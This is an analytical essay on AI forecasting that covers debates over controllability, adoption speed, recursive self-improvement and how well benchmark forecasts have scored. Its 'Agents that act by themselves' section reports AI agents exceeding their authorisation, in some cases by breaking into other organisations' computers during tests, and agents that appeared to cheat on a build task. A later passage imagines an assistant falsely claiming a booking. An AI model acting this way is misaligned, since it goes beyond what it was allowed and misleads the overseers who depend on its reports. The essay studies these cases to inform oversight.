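Pope answers that no attacker is searching for weaknesses while a model is being trained. A filter that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. He argues that a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training process won't change to defeat it. He accepts that users attack models after release, but considers that a separate problem. Extreme pain or hunger could make almost anyone act badly too, but nobody concludes from this that all people have bad values.

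This is a strong reply to anyone who treats training as a contest with an enemy, but it is less reassuring about the number of failures, which can accumulate even if nothing adapts. If developers used a 99% reliable method on 50 separate models, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The harm from a failure would depend on whether developers could recognise the faulty model before giving it access to anything important.

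In a reply to *My Objections*, a commenter distinguishes computer security from ordinary engineering by whether the system is "thinking back". Pope and the commenter agree that a misaligned AI would think back and that the laws governing training do not. They disagree about how many combinations of training data and objectives would produce such an AI. Answering that question requires experiments on trained models, because comparisons with software can't settle it.

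Nora Belrose, who wrote *AI is easy to control* with Pope, is optimistic because developers can read and change every number in a model, which makes it a "white box" like ordinary software. In the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, she says their argument holds even if future systems don't resemble language models, as long as developers align them with methods that use this access, rather than with rewards and punishments from outside or carefully worded prompts.

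*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding them. The work on decimals and sign errors supports this, because researchers with full access to small, well-studied models still struggled to trace simple arithmetic mistakes. It doesn't refute Belrose, because training uses the weights to change behaviour without anyone needing to understand them. But a developer who doesn't understand a change has to rely on tests to learn what it did, and tests on learned systems are less informative than tests on programs.

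### Lessons about the people and systems around a model

In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Steven Byrnes raises a different doubt, that competition and poor coordination could lead to disaster even if controlling AI turned out to be technically easy, because a hurried company might not use a good control method. Software offers much better precedents for this problem, because companies and their incentives are much the same whether they make programs or models.

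*Security Mindset* reports that leaders' support for security, expressed through incentives, was the best predictor of how many flaws an organisation's software had. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a flaw as closed without fixing it. Outside pressure was weaker. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions in fines, but its share price soon recovered. These are a practitioner's recollections, not measurements, though they fit Anderson's argument that security fails when the losses fall on someone else. The point about incentives applies whether a product's behaviour comes from code or from training.

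In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people usually can't judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how someone will use it. A model can't determine whether a requested essay is a pupil's homework, or whether a persuasive e-mail is for a marketer or a fraudster. It could be sure of refusing the fraudster only by refusing to write e-mails. So most defences have to be outside the model, such as in e-mail filters that catch fraud whoever wrote it.

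They also point out that a company can spot abuse more easily by reviewing an account with hundreds of requests than by judging each request as it arrives. Banks and e-mail providers have long relied on this kind of monitoring, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. But it works only when the company runs the model itself, because the developer of a downloadable model never sees the requests.

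*AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects that some safety measures belong in the model, and that choosing where to intervene takes case-by-case judgement. The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also make an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and think models should refuse to produce it.

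In 2024 they also applied the argument to freely available models, and judged that these added little risk in finding software flaws compared with existing tools. Comparing a model with what attackers already have is still a sound method, but their conclusion needs rechecking now that Anthropic has held back a model because of its hacking ability.

Schneier's advice about the software around a model also holds up better than his comparison with cryptography. He points out that an attacker who wants an image system to mistake a turtle for a gun would find it easier to break into the computer and switch the two labels than to craft an adversarial example. Every AI system includes a good deal of ordinary software, and he expects most attacks to target it. Fifty years of experience with passwords, updates and access limits applies directly to that software.

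Programmes that reward people for reporting flaws work only partly for systems that learn. They still uncover failures, but they work so well for ordinary software because the developer can then fix the fault. A company that learns its model misbehaves in some unusual situation may only be able to train against that example, add a filter or withdraw a feature. Forecasters should therefore not assume that a rise in reported failures means a rise in repairs.

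### Agents that act by themselves

Most of this debate began when language models could only write replies. Pope argued in 2023 that attempts to make ChatGPT misbehave came from its users, and that the model didn't steer conversations towards breaking its own rules. Models now also work as agents, which run programs and use other people's systems for hours at a time.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had done things they weren't authorised to do, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. The Morris worm and the cash-machine frauds each began with a person's deliberate act, so neither helps predict how often agents will exceed their authority unprompted.

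Milder cases can occur in everyday development. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $916. Google said that the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and that staff then added measures against cheating and reran the task. Google didn't release the prompt, code or logs, so outsiders can't check what the agents did or whether the new measures worked. People in aviation and medicine learn from accidents partly because investigators can examine the records, but AI companies can withhold theirs.

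Pope's main point still holds, because none of this shows that training is a contest with an enemy. But this does weaken the assumption that a trained system will stay within its limits unless a user pushes it out. It also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a tool people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. They could fairly answer that the remedy is better access control, which is ordinary engineering.

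Access limits seem to be the most useful lesson from ordinary software. The practitioner's most reliable repairs made a kind of mistake impossible. For example, one kind of memory flaw disappeared from web applications once developers could no longer manage memory directly. Similarly, an agent that has no password for a database can't use that password to misuse the database, however its training turned out. But the limits are themselves software, and an agent good at finding flaws may find one in them. Limits also make agents less useful, since a company that wants an agent to handle its accounts has to let it into the accounts. It will be easier for forecasters to observe how many companies accept this tradeoff than to observe what is going on inside the models.

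## Could AI spread faster than its precedents by doing the work of adoption itself?

A company that uses an AI agent for bookkeeping could also have it write the software that links the accounts to the firm's other systems, and teach staff to use that software. With electric motors, factory owners had to wait for engineers and managers to work out how to redesign the factories. If AI can do much of this work itself, the decades that earlier technologies needed may be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

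### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think those decades are still the best guide. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a separate reason for delay at each stage between a new method and its effects on society.

| Stage | What limits its speed | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing is costly | The field sidelined neural networks for decades |
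| Innovation | Developers need feedback from real use, which can be slow or dangerous to collect | Self-driving cars took more than twenty years |
| Adoption | People have to change their habits and learn a tool's risks | In 2024 many Americans used generative AI, but for few of their work hours |
| Diffusion | Firms, laws and norms have to change | Factories needed new layouts |

They explain the delay in innovation by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because bad moves in practice do no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But a driving mistake can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last.

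The essay's main evidence from safety-critical work is a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, in order to make decisions about them. Most use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. None use transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI adoption is slow, because it is hard to predict how a complicated model will behave in use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

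The Epic case gives hospitals good reason to be cautious, but the list of 50 uses is weaker evidence about how fast AI will spread. If regression predicts reoffending nearly as well as a newer model, courts have had little reason to switch, so their continued use of old methods doesn't show how long they would wait to adopt something much better.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it. They argued that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They thought it strange that interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since their forecast doesn't depend on slow technical progress.

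Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that deployment is not diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But some barriers to adoption can fall quickly. By their own account, the use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI automated the choice of when to think in GPT-5, so that users didn't need to change their habits.

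### Which causes of delay AI could remove

People who expect AI to spread faster than electricity or computers rely on several mechanisms, and each would remove a different obstacle.

AI reaches people over existing networks, so they don't have to wait for power lines or affordable machines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and think it has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they add that slow delivery used to give people time to learn. By the time a family bought a computer in the 1990s, someone in it had often used one at work or at a friend's house. Today everyone gets a new model at once, before they have had time to learn how to use it.

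AI that writes software and trains people to use it would remove a bigger obstacle. Before a firm can use a model, someone has to connect it to the firm's records, write business-specific rules and show people how to use the result. OpenAI sends its own engineers to do this for customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. If coding agents could do most of what those engineers do, firms would no longer have to wait for scarce programmers, and every employee could have an AI tutor. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a social-media recommendation system can need on the order of a million lines of code around its models. This is a weaker reason to expect slow adoption now that AI can write some of that code.

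But an agent can't give itself permission to read patients' records, and much of what a firm knows isn't written down. An agent also can't make separate organisations agree to change together. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

A firm might avoid most of the reorganisation if AI could fill an existing job. Offices are already set up for workers who read e-mail, attend meetings and ask a colleague when something is unclear. An AI system that could do this would not need a new layout, and it could pick up unwritten knowledge the way a new recruit does. The firm would still need someone to take legal responsibility for the AI's mistakes, and many jobs include physical work. Software that drives well on the motorway replaces only part of a truck driver's job. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's description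 of the rest, which includes inspecting and repairing the truck, securing the load, keeping food cold and dealing with paperwork at the depot.

Reliability is a further problem. In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but wouldn't book London by accident and then claim to have booked Paris. An employer can't leave an AI unsupervised if it sometimes does that, however good its average performance.

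New firms built around AI have no old routines to replace, but they still have to comply with the law and earn the public's trust. Several of the companies developing self-driving cars had no existing taxi business to protect, yet safety and regulation did much to determine which ones succeeded. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of why it fell behind.

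The last mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research. It could make AI reliable enough to use the other routes sooner, though it removes no obstacle in the office directly. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, regards it as central and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it. In their guide they answered that faster research wouldn't overcome the external limits. That seems right for a clinical trial, which takes as long as patients take to respond. It is less convincing for limits that exist because AI makes mistakes. If managers and regulators have good reasons to be slow to trust AI, a much more reliable system would weaken those reasons.

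### Economic history as a series of accelerations

Most precedents for AI's effects come from the last 250 years. Over a much longer period, economic growth has sped up greatly, and some people expect AI to speed it up again. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson divided history into growth modes. He roughly estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era.

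Economic growth became nearly 300 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson suggested that machines able to fully replace human labour could cause such a jump, because factories could then produce workers as fast as they produce anything else.

Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and estimates of output in prehistory are largely guesses about population. Doubling the economy in a month would also mean doubling its mines, power stations and factories, or finding ways to do without them. Hanson's sequence is still a good reason not to treat 2% annual growth as a law, since growth had to accelerate to reach that rate, but it doesn't establish that AI will cause the next acceleration.

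Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) supplies a mechanism. Developers train AI with what he calls effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

effective compute = computing × algorithmic efficiency

More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. This speeds up research and attracts investment, which lead to better algorithms and more chips, so effective compute grows faster. Davidson used this loop to estimate the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

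That forecast covers what AI could do, not how much work employers will have given it, so a forecaster could accept Davidson's three years and still expect offices to take decades to adopt AI. The standard objection to the loop is that research tasks AI can't speed up would limit how fast the loop runs, the same bottleneck that limited software teams.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why extra AI researchers might not clear such a bottleneck. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much research AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. A model that combines the two implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This seems implausible, because some of his ideas might not occur to any of them. The Foundation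 for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the effective workforces of leading AI companies will soon grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI. How much that speeds up research will depend on whether the new workers can do the hardest parts.

### How strong the research loop was in 2026

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers a little to AI that designs its successor alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the dispute by asking a narrower question. Would AI progress keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing? In their model it would if:

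r × e × s > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The term e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and s is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

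From past data they estimate that r is about 1 and s about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady, because research gets harder. For AI to keep progress steady by itself, the extra 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by about 15% (1/6.5).

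To see whether AI is that helpful yet, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported that using Claude had made them about four times as productive. Taking that at face value, each point added:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

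At 9% a point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about 50%, so the acceleration would fade without more people or chips. Even below the threshold, the same figures imply that a lasting 10% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually improve algorithms by more than 20%, about twice as much as without the feedback.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The first row below is Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation, and the others change one assumption each.

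| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain over 16 points | 9% | 15% |
| Twofold gain over 16 points | 4% | 15% |
| Fourfold gain, but only in the third of research that depends on staff time | 3% | 15% |
| Fourfold gain, all of it from the latest 8 points | 17% | 15% |
| Return to research of 1.9 instead of 1 | 9% | 8% |

The second and third rows are probably closer to the true average since 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR, a group that measures AI abilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers. Research also depends on computing for experiments, not just staff time. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent surge, which the fourth row represents, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In METR's *Economics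 of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 1.9 in the last row comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose more than 20 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper reports estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If the return stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues agree that AI does not yet help with research enough to trigger this.

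"Nothing else got in the way" is a large assumption. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce such an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Training a leading model can also take three months or more.

Some improvements are also limited. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Progress would also stall if AI could improve only one of two necessary processes. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts". A forecaster who saw only the first few months of one could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

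### What the companies report

AI companies' own figures suggest the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic says AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. It also says the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

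These figures show how much the companies use AI, and less directly how much faster they discover things. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026, but a similar increase on GitHub led to a much smaller increase in finished software. A hundredfold rise can also start from almost nothing. The companies sell the tools they praise, and outsiders can't check most of the numbers.

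Anthropic's comparison of its staff's and models' choices about what to do next in a research project is more informative. Models released in 2025 chose better than the staff about half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This is evidence of progress in judgement, which many people expected to remain a bottleneck. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

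Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has estimated a 60% chance that such a system will exist by the end of 2028. He compares it to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself without any outside technology. For today's AI, the comparison is weakest on outside technology, because AI needs chips and electricity that it can't make.

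Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* forecasts that models will become central to developing their successors, but that each extra agent will add more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet rule this out. If the forecast is right, rapid growth in the number of agents should produce smaller and smaller improvements in algorithms.

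### Revenue as a test of adoption

Revenue is better evidence of adoption than the companies' accounts of their research, because it requires customers to pay. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and Anthropic's has grown faster. Revenue has grown much faster than the share of workers using AI, so existing customers must be buying more or paying for more expensive uses.

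Growth like this can't last long. If the industry's revenue started at 0.2% of a country's GDP and tripled every year, it would pass 16% after four years. So within a few years either revenue growth will slow sharply or AI will become one of the largest industries in the economy. The second outcome would be hard to reconcile with a transformation that takes decades. But spending on AI wouldn't prove that customers had become more productive, and falling prices could reduce revenue while use was still rising.

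Revenue also links forecasts of AI adoption to forecasts of model improvement, which are otherwise best kept apart. AI developers need money for chips, and most of it has come from investors who expect large sales later. If offices adopt AI slowly and those sales don't arrive, investors may stop paying for bigger training runs, and models will improve more slowly too. If adoption speeds up instead, revenue pays for more computing, and better models may win more customers. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that developers have strong incentives to get their systems permitted and adopted across the economy, and so can't treat deployment as optional.

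Political resistance can also weaken this loop. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Narayanan and Kapoor describe external limits mainly as limits on using AI, but opposition to data centres suggests that some of these limits could also slow its development.

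A feedback loop confined to AI research might also have little effect elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from broad ones useful across the economy. AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of coding and mathematics. Research on algorithms could therefore accelerate while AI remained mediocre at running a sales department. In that case, *AI 2027* would be right about the feedback loop, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that offices adopt AI slowly.

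### What would change each side's mind

In the joint Asterisk essay, both sides define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys such a system within the next decade. They don't expect that anyone could build it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. In their guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

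That test is clear, but it comes late because the change would already be under way. Narayanan has mentioned an earlier sign. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion of the essay, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The Paris example is a reasonable way to judge whether an assistant works. If it usually books the right flight but sometimes invents a booking, it doesn't yet work in the sense that would matter to an employer.

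*AI 2027* doesn't state an equally explicit condition for giving up its view, but its predictions imply some. It predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. If a company reached that point and its models kept improving at the old rate for another year or two, the central mechanism would have failed. The authors also think that basic unreliability, such as botching a flight booking, will probably disappear within ten years. If it is still common in 2035, that would be strong evidence for the other side. As of late 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, but a missed median is weak evidence because each author gave a later date an even chance.

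Both sides already expect several impressive developments, so these would not help settle the dispute. Kapoor and colleagues all think AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agree that automating part of AI research will speed up the research overall, but not dramatically, because something else will become the bottleneck. Anthropic's 26% figure is therefore consistent with both views.

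*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, proposes that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or completes, without help, software projects that last several weeks. Those are sensible triggers for preparing earlier. But if people still had to do the hardest tenth of the research, Narayanan and Kapoor could expect that tenth to limit the pace of the whole.

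A better test would be whether algorithms improve faster when staff and computing for experiments grow no faster than before. Outsiders can't run this test at present, because Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and only rough estimates of how they divide the rest of their research spending between people and experiments. Kapoor and colleagues all think that a rapid, secret acceleration would be dangerous, and want companies to publish more about what their systems can do.

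Outsiders can more easily observe whether AI can do the work of adoption. A hospital group or an insurer could ask agents to connect its systems, rewrite its procedures and train its staff, then record how long each step took and what delayed it. If the whole job took months, and regulators and insurers accepted the result, that would be strong evidence against the forecast that adoption will take decades, even if AI research had not accelerated. If the agents finished their part in a week and the organisation then spent three years on approvals and contracts, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence that the remaining delays have causes outside the technology.

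## Do historical comparisons or measured AI trends forecast better?

Letting AI agents reorganise a hospital group would test these forecasts directly, but the result might take years. Until then, people can judge a forecast by how well its method has worked before. Researchers have tested analogies on disputes whose outcomes they already knew, and some forecasts based on measurements of AI can now be checked against what happened.

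### Predicting real disputes from similar cases

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over water. Each expert read a short description, usually disguised, and chose from three to six possible outcomes. Some experts relied on their own judgement. Others listed similar cases they knew, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which possible outcome best matched how it had ended. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast. Their 2004 working paper of the same title gives the details.

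| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Unaided experts | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled one case | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

When experts had direct experience of a similar case, meaning that they or someone close to them had been involved in it, their forecasts were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% when they knew the case only from other people's accounts. General expertise helped much less, and specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse with the method than those with less experience. In a companion study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), unaided experts were little better than chance. INFORMS's *Don’t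 Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that high-confidence forecasts were right less often (28%) than low-confidence ones (41%).

These results are encouraging, but the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and the water dispute accounts for much of the overall gain. Without it, the averages fall to 39% for structured analogies and 29% for unaided judgement. The researchers also didn't assign experts to methods at random. People who could recall two cases from experience may have understood the dispute better anyway, so their accuracy may not be due entirely to the method.

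The fixed rule seems to have helped too. In 22 cases, experts listed their analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

People who compare AI with electricity usually do few of the things that worked in this experiment. Nobody alive managed a factory in 1900, so everyone relies on other people's accounts. Many forecasters argue from a single precedent that they chose themselves, often knowing what it would imply. They also have to predict a date or a growth rate, which is harder than picking one of three outcomes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for collecting several cases and setting the rule in advance than for any particular forecast about AI.

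Green and Armstrong give an example of how relying on a single comparison can go wrong. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine largely by comparing the site with Milford Haven, a British port. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Comparing AI with the internet carries a similar risk, because the internet's effects are still unfolding.

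### From a few analogies to a reference class

A forecaster can use the outcomes of a reference class, a group of similar cases, instead of searching for the single closest case. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was developing a new school curriculum in Israel with a small team. The team expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague how similar projects had gone. The colleague said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project ended up taking eight years.

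Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into a planning method. The planner collects completed projects of the same kind, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and increases the new estimate to match. British guidance from 2004 told rail planners to add 40% if they would accept an even chance of going over budget, or 57% to cut that chance to one in five. Planners could choose how much risk to accept because the percentages came from dozens of finished railways.

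AI forecasters have far fewer cases. The table uses three precedents and shows, for each, the delay between an early landmark and when productivity growth clearly picked up.

| Technology | Landmark | Productivity gains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | about 1830 | 61 years |
| Electricity | First factory motors, 1883 | about 1920 | 37 years |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1995 | 24 years |

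If AI were simply another draw from the same population, the chance of its delay falling between the shortest and longest of n past delays would be:

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With three cases, the chance that a new case falls within their range is 50%, so someone who forecasts a delay of 24 to 61 years on this basis should expect to be wrong half the time. With 50 cases the chance would be 96%, although the range would probably be wider.

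The three delays also get shorter, each about 0.6 times the one before, which suggests they don't come from one unchanging population. If that pattern continued, AI's delay would be about 15 years, but many other patterns fit three numbers equally well. A worse problem is that the list contains only technologies that eventually succeeded. Kahneman's colleague could also count the teams that gave up, but there is no agreed list of technologies that looked general-purpose and then disappointed.

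### Scoring David's comparison

Paul David's 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer is the best-known historical comparison old enough to check against what happened. He didn't say when the gains from computers would come or how large they would be, so how accurate we judge him to be depends on how literally we read him.

His broad point was that the benefits of computers were delayed but would still come. Judged on that point, his forecast did very well, because the computer boom began about five years later.

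David's comparison of computers with electricity, taken literally, predicted the timing of the computer boom poorly. He matched 1990 with 1900, so the factory boom of the 1920s would correspond to the 2010s. The computer boom was over by 2005, so a firm that had planned around the electricity dates would have missed all of it. This supports David's own warning against taking the comparison literally.

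The evidence on his explanation is mixed. Firms that combined computers with decentralised work did better, as he would have expected. But part of the boom came from manufacturers getting better at making computers, which didn't depend on offices reorganising.

Jovanovic and Rousseau used the same precedent to make a bolder forecast, that growth in the first half of this century would exceed growth in the 1950s and 1960s. Halfway through their forecast period, productivity growth has mostly been slower than it was in those decades. The comparison between electricity and computers has therefore produced one good forecast and one that looks poor so far. Even this record probably makes such comparisons look more reliable than they are, since people remember David's paper partly because the boom came. A fair test would score every such comparison that economists published around 1990, including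 the forgotten ones.

### Extending measured trends

Forecasters who start from AI itself fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. They mainly use three kinds of measurement.

A scaling law relates a model's errors to the resources that went into training it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

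Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with 70 billion weights (N), trained on 1.4 trillion text fragments (D), has a predicted loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. Later researchers disputed the exact constants, but loss has fallen regularly enough for developers to plan training runs around the trend. The trend doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that one with a loss of 1.94 can't.

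METR's time horizon is closer to what people want to know. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the success rates. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do a task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

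METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth would bring it to about 58 hours (a week and a half of full-time work) at the slower rate and 275 hours (seven weeks) at the faster one.

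The Epoch Capabilities Index puts different AI tests on one scale. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model that together best explain the scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. The scale has no natural zero, so the index has no meaningful doubling time and forecasters extend it in points per year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used data to December 2025 and found that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend implied about 166 by September 2026. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 that month, so the straight-line forecast was accurate to within about one point.

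All these methods need tests that the best models can still fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so its latest figures can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed. In September 2026 Epoch declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch can continue its index only if it keeps adding harder tests.

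### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses predictions from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so they anticipated much faster progress than the general public.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
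|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
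| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but much further off on revenue and public opinion. Epoch suggests they had less good data to extrapolate from on real-world effects. The revenue question used an out-of-date starting value, but this explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, which was the highest growth in the range many respondents used, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

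Experts with more conventional views have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems and that earlier models had already solved three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the result was less surprising than it sounds. But the institute's earlier work had found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

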